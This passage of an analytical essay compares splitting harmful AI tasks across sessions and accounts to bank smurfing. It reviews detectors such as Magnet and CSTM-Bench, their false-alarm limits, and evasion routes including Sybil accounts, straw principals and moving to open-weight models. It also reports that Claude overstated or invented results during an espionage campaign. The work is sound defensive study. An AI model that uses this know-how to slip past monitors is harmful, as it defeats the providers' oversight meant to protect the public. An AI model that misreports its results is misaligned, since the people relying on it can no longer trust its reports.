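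The model reads the AI's output but not the user's requests, because a user can give an innocent reason for almost any request and would find it harder to disguise the output.

As a formula, each session j has a string of zeros and ones, v(j), with a one for every component that the session produced. The user's combined marks are

V = v(1) OR v(2) OR … OR v(n),

where OR gives a one if at least one session has a one in that position. Magnet flags the user when, for some dangerous project T,

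(components of T marked in V) / (components that T requires) ≥ θ.

The provider chooses the threshold θ. Suppose a project requires five components and θ is 60%.

| Session | Marks for this session | Combined marks | Share of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 20% |
| Second | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 20% |
| Third | 1 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 | 40% |
| Fourth | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 | 60%: flagged |

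No session produced more than two components, but together they produced three. The third session also repeated the first component, which did not raise the count, whereas a second deposit of $9,000 doubles a bank's total.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The counts below assume 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, a split consistent with their percentages.

| Detector | Attacks found | False alarms | F1 score |
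|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 | 61.0 |
| Judges a user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 121 (72.0%) | 7 | 81.8 |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 | 84.0 |

Most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions, since Magnet found only five more attacks than the detector that picked out 20 messages. The stronger evidence for Magnet's list of components comes from a second test, in which the researchers filled the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the other detector's recall (the share of attacks it found) fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73% throughout the test. With 5 to 15 copies, though, the other detector did about as well as Magnet or better.

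Six false alarms in 168 harmless cases is a rate of 3.6%. If one in 10,000 of a provider's million users were assembling something dangerous, the provider would catch about 75 of those 100 users and flag about 36,000 innocent people.

Long-standing customers could fare worse, because Magnet's marks never expire. If each of a programmer's sessions has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing each of the five components for an innocent reason, the chance that she has produced at least three is under 1% after 100 sessions and about 74% after 1,000. Banks restart their cash totals every day, which protects regular customers but also helps patient launderers. Magnet's marks could expire after some months, but that would also help patient attackers. Isak and Dressman found that Magnet still worked when they added harmless sessions to attacks, but that doesn't show what happens to innocent users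 with long histories.

Magnet also finds only projects that experts have already broken down. The tests used just two.

### Reading the whole log

A language model might detect a divided task without a list if it could read everything a user had done. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* with CSTM-Bench, a benchmark of 54 invented scenarios that average about twenty sessions each. In 26 of them, an attack runs across several sessions. Another 14 contain ordinary work, and the last 14 contain harmless work that looks suspicious, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request.

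The benchmark has two versions. In the first, every attack includes at least one session that looks suspicious by itself. For the second, another AI reworded those sessions, and the judge then found no single session suspicious in 12 of the 26 attacks. The same Claude model did all the judging, but it received different amounts of the record.

| What the model reads | Attacks found, first version | Attacks found, second version | False alarms in 28 harmless scenarios |
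|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| The whole log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| A ranked memory of 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

With the whole log, the model found 23 attacks in the first version but only 13 in the second. The limit on how much text it could take in doesn't explain the drop, since the longest log filled less than 15% of it. Azarafrooz blames dilution, meaning that the many harmless sessions outweighed the few that mattered. Strong evidence for this is that six of the attacks the model missed in the whole log each included at least one session it had flagged when it read that session alone.

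The ranked memory keeps the 50 messages that stand out most and discards the rest before the model reads anything. This removed much of the dilution and halved the false alarms. But the ranking can discard a message that matters. In the second version, the model found one attack when it read the whole log but missed it when it used the ranked memory.

The benchmark is too small to settle which method is best. The 95% confidence intervals for 13 attacks out of 26 runs (about 32% to 68%) and 19 out of 26 (about 54% to 86%) overlap. Azarafrooz asks readers to treat the numbers as directional, and used models from only one company. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a provider can solve the problem simply by giving a model more to read.

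### Activity spread over several accounts

Isak and Dressman add up sessions by user ID and assume that each user keeps to one account. They leave activity spread over several accounts, or several companies' models, to future work. In the example above, if the fourth session had come from a second account, the first account would have stayed at 40% and the second reached only 20%. Banks have the same problem when couriers with different names deposit one person's cash. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by keys such as payment methods, devices and internet addresses, which are much like the ones banks use.

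*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that links accounts by what their users ask for. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score, then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together. About 99% of requests pass with almost no extra delay.

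Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while wrongly refusing 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 55% at the same rate of wrongful refusals. The advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a real provider would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They say their monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem. The monitor also caught people who weren't dividing a task, because they had tried versions of the same forbidden request from different accounts.

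In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied distillation campaigns whose accounts share no payment card, address or device, so the provider can detect them only from their requests. Khilar added simulated campaigns to real chatbot traffic, each with 50 accounts that sent about as many requests as ordinary users. Checking one account at a time caught almost nothing. Checking for groups of accounts with unusually similar topics caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

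However, the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts the monitor was watching. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended 1%. Among 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%.

The banking cases suggest four predictions about divided AI tasks. Some of these experiments bear on them, but none is a full test.

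### Limits on each agent will fail collectively

A limit on each account does little to restrict a group that can easily add accounts. At Commonwealth Bank, a limit of A$10,000 a day on each of sixteen accounts would still have let a syndicate deposit A$14.4 million in ninety days. If a provider allows each agent L actions a day, N agents can together take N × L actions a day.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, discusses a warning that specialised agents could together acquire a dangerous capability even if no single agent crosses a risk threshold. The report suggests hard limits on the actions and resources of each agent or each orchestration (a group of agents working together on a job). A limit on the whole group is the better safeguard, but the provider has to know which agents belong to the group. Someone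 who wants to avoid the limit will present them as unrelated. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many.

A provider could test the prediction on groups of accounts that it has already linked by payment card. It would lower the limit on each account in a randomly chosen half of the groups, then track every group's total activity for some weeks. If the prediction is right, the restricted groups will open more accounts and their totals will recover. Khilar's result also supports the prediction, but only weakly, because the simulated campaigns were designed to use ordinary amounts of traffic.

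### Activity will move to the least watchful provider

TD's executives believed that launderers had come to them after other banks brought in safeguards, but they had no figures from those banks. Moving is probably easier for someone who runs AI agents, who may only need to change a software setting, than for a launderer, who needs new accounts and perhaps a corrupt employee. Khilar cites a US government advisory on distillation campaigns that automatically switch to another route when they lose access to one.

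Khilar proposes that a provider slow down a suspicious group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and check whether other accounts on its service take up the work. Because the periods are random, ordinary changes in traffic cannot explain a consistent shift. In simulations, the test took twelve weeks and detected every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, but it also flagged innocent teams with backup accounts 82 to 98% of the time.

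Two providers could run the same test together. One would tighten a safeguard in random weeks, and the other would check whether similar requests to its own models rose in those weeks. They would still miss anyone who moved to an open-weight model, which people can run on their own computers with no provider watching, and those people would seem to have given up.

### Adding up by principal will beat adding up by instance

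An instance is one running copy of an agent, and one principal may have many. The banking evidence is strongest for adding up activity by principal instead of by instance. Arslan Shaffi and Salman Khan's deposits averaged about A$17,700 per account, but totaled A$1.78 million when police added them up by depositor. Magnet is a first step toward this for AI. It adds up activity by user instead of by session, which raised the share of attacks found from 45% to 75%.

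Researchers could next distribute the sessions in Magnet's scenarios among several accounts, then compare the attacks found and the false alarms when they add up activity by session, account, payment card and verified person. The false alarms matter because a principal may be a company with thousands of employees, whose sessions might innocently cover most of the list within a week.

Finding the principal is difficult. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that no current standard guarantees that others can count AI voters as distinct entities. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying an agent's program code to an operator who has proved their identity with a biometric check.

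*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system that China has built to link AI agents to the people they belong to. A person proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The State Information Center, a separate agency, receives a code in place of the person's name and links each of the person's agents to that code. The center can therefore group one person's agents without knowing who the person is, while the ministry knows the person but not the agents. A legal authority must get information from both agencies to connect a person to their agents. This resembles the arrangement at TMNL, where analysts saw coded payments and only the banks could look up the names.

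Businesses that deal with the agents receive neither the name nor the code, so an online shop that bans one agent can't recognise the next one from the same person. Only the center can add up what all of one person's agents do, and this also gives it a profile of everything they do on services that require identification. He and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that run the system, acknowledge that nothing technical prevents the state from combining both halves.

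They also expect a market in "straw principals", people who pass the identity check for somebody else, much like nominee account holders. Each straw needs to pass the check only once and can then register any number of agents, which makes straws cheap. But all the agents registered by one straw share a code, so the center can still add up what they do. To hide a large group, the real principal would need many straws, just as a launderer needs many mules. Even if the center found the group, each code would identify a straw rather than the real principal.

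The July 2026 paper says the system was due to open to the public that quarter. The paper gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how common straws are.

### Providers will need to share what they know

In its report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic said that it could see only how the operators used Claude and called for more sharing of threat information across the industry. If a user divides a task among several companies' models, each company may see too few parts to flag the user. The part that connects the others may not be in any company's records. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, for example, an open-weight model coordinated the work.

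The banking evidence for this prediction is weaker than it first appears. In Project Hertha, banks found 44% of illicit accounts on their own and 49% with the payment system's help, so sharing was useful but not strictly necessary. A similar experiment could give a detector one AI provider's records and then several providers' records, while keeping the number of alerts the same. If the detector finds nearly as many divided tasks with one provider's records as with several, the prediction is wrong.

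Providers might be able to detect a divided task by sharing marks instead of conversations. In the five-component example, one company could hold the marks 1 0 1 0 0 and another 0 0 0 1 0, and the combined string, 1 0 1 1 0, would reach the threshold. The companies would have to use the same list of components and know that the accounts were linked. They would also need rules for correcting mistakes, since putting marks next to a customer's name amounts to accusing that customer.

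Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from many organisations meet on the open internet, no infrastructure yet exists for monitoring them all together. There are few enough large AI providers that they could start building it among themselves.

### Copies need no recruiting

Smurfing organisations often relied on relatives because a stranger might run off with the cash. A copy of an AI agent needs no commission and has no use for stolen money, and *Toward Web 4.0* notes that copying an agent's capabilities costs almost nothing. Pay and trust, which limited the growth of smurfing, therefore hardly apply. But accounts, payment cards and identity checks still cost money and usually involve a person somewhere, so providers have good reason to look there for links between agents.

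Copies of an AI model may still fail the person directing them. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results during the espionage campaign and sometimes invented them, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. An AI model can also refuse a task. Isak and Dressman tried two harmful projects on nine models and found that the success rate rose from 18.7% when a project was presented in a single request to 37.4% when it was divided across separate sessions. For two of the models, however, dividing the project made no meaningful difference.

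A model's refusals are also less independent of each other than tellers' suspicions. The earlier estimate that 910 transactions carry a 60% chance of detection assumed that each had an independent chance. Copies of one model tend to respond alike, so if the first accepts a task, the next hundred probably will too. But a provider that improves the model's safeguards improves them in every copy it runs, whereas a bank has no comparable way to make all of a launderer's mules more honest.

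### The provider has the content

AI providers can read their customers' requests, as Anthropic did with the distillers'. A provider is like a bank that owns all five branches in the $90,000 example and hears every conversation at the counter. It can compare accounts itself, whereas American banks sharing information under Section 314(b) must wait for another institution to answer a request.

CSTM-Bench shows that this may help little unless the provider selects what to read. The Dutch data protection authority's objection to pooling payment data also applies to comparing everyone's requests, and more strongly, because people tell chatbots things that never appear in a bank statement. Brown and colleagues' monitor limits the intrusion somewhat, since only a small share of requests reach the model that compares accounts, but the software still has to process all of them.

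### When dividing work is normal

The biggest difference from smurfing may be that agents routinely divide work for innocent reasons. A programmer who asks an agent to update a large program may start dozens of sessions, each with one small part of the job and no record of the rest, without anyone wanting to avoid a safeguard. Banks also see legitimate patterns that look like smurfing, such as payroll, but ten people who each deposit just under $10,000 for the same principal are suspicious in a way that ten agents working on parts of one program are not.

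In experiments, monitors meant to detect divided tasks have also flagged harmless work. Khilar simulated customers who used three or ten accounts to test a model on a standard set of mathematics questions. These customers triggered the group monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as a distillation campaign did. In CSTM-Bench, the model that read the whole log raised no false alarms on ordinary work but flagged half of the harmless scenarios whose pattern looked suspicious.

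A better monitor can't always fix this. Khilar gives a simple proof. Suppose that in a share π of all weeks, some innocent group makes requests that follow exactly the same pattern as a campaign's. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability β must then also flag the innocent group with probability β, so it raises false alarms in at least π × β of the weeks without a campaign. If the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, then

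β ≤ α / π.

If such an innocent group appears in 20% of weeks and the monitor raises false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. To do better, the provider must use information other than the requests, such as who pays for the accounts.

Knowing some of a campaign's accounts in advance helps a monitor a great deal. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96 to 100% of the total, but it was also given the campaign's size and used thresholds set with hindsight. An investigator who has linked a few accounts by payment card could therefore use the content of their requests to look for the others, much as the Los Angeles inquiry began with one branch's suspicion and uncovered a scheme across more than 500 branches.

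Providers could also ask customers to register agents that work together. A software company has little reason to hide that its two hundred agents belong to it, and registration would give the provider an innocent explanation for their similar requests. The provider could then concentrate on unregistered accounts that act together. Some honest customers would still look suspicious, such as departments of one company that bought access separately. Criminals could also register through shell companies like the ones that opened accounts at TD, so the provider should still assess the combined work of each registered group.
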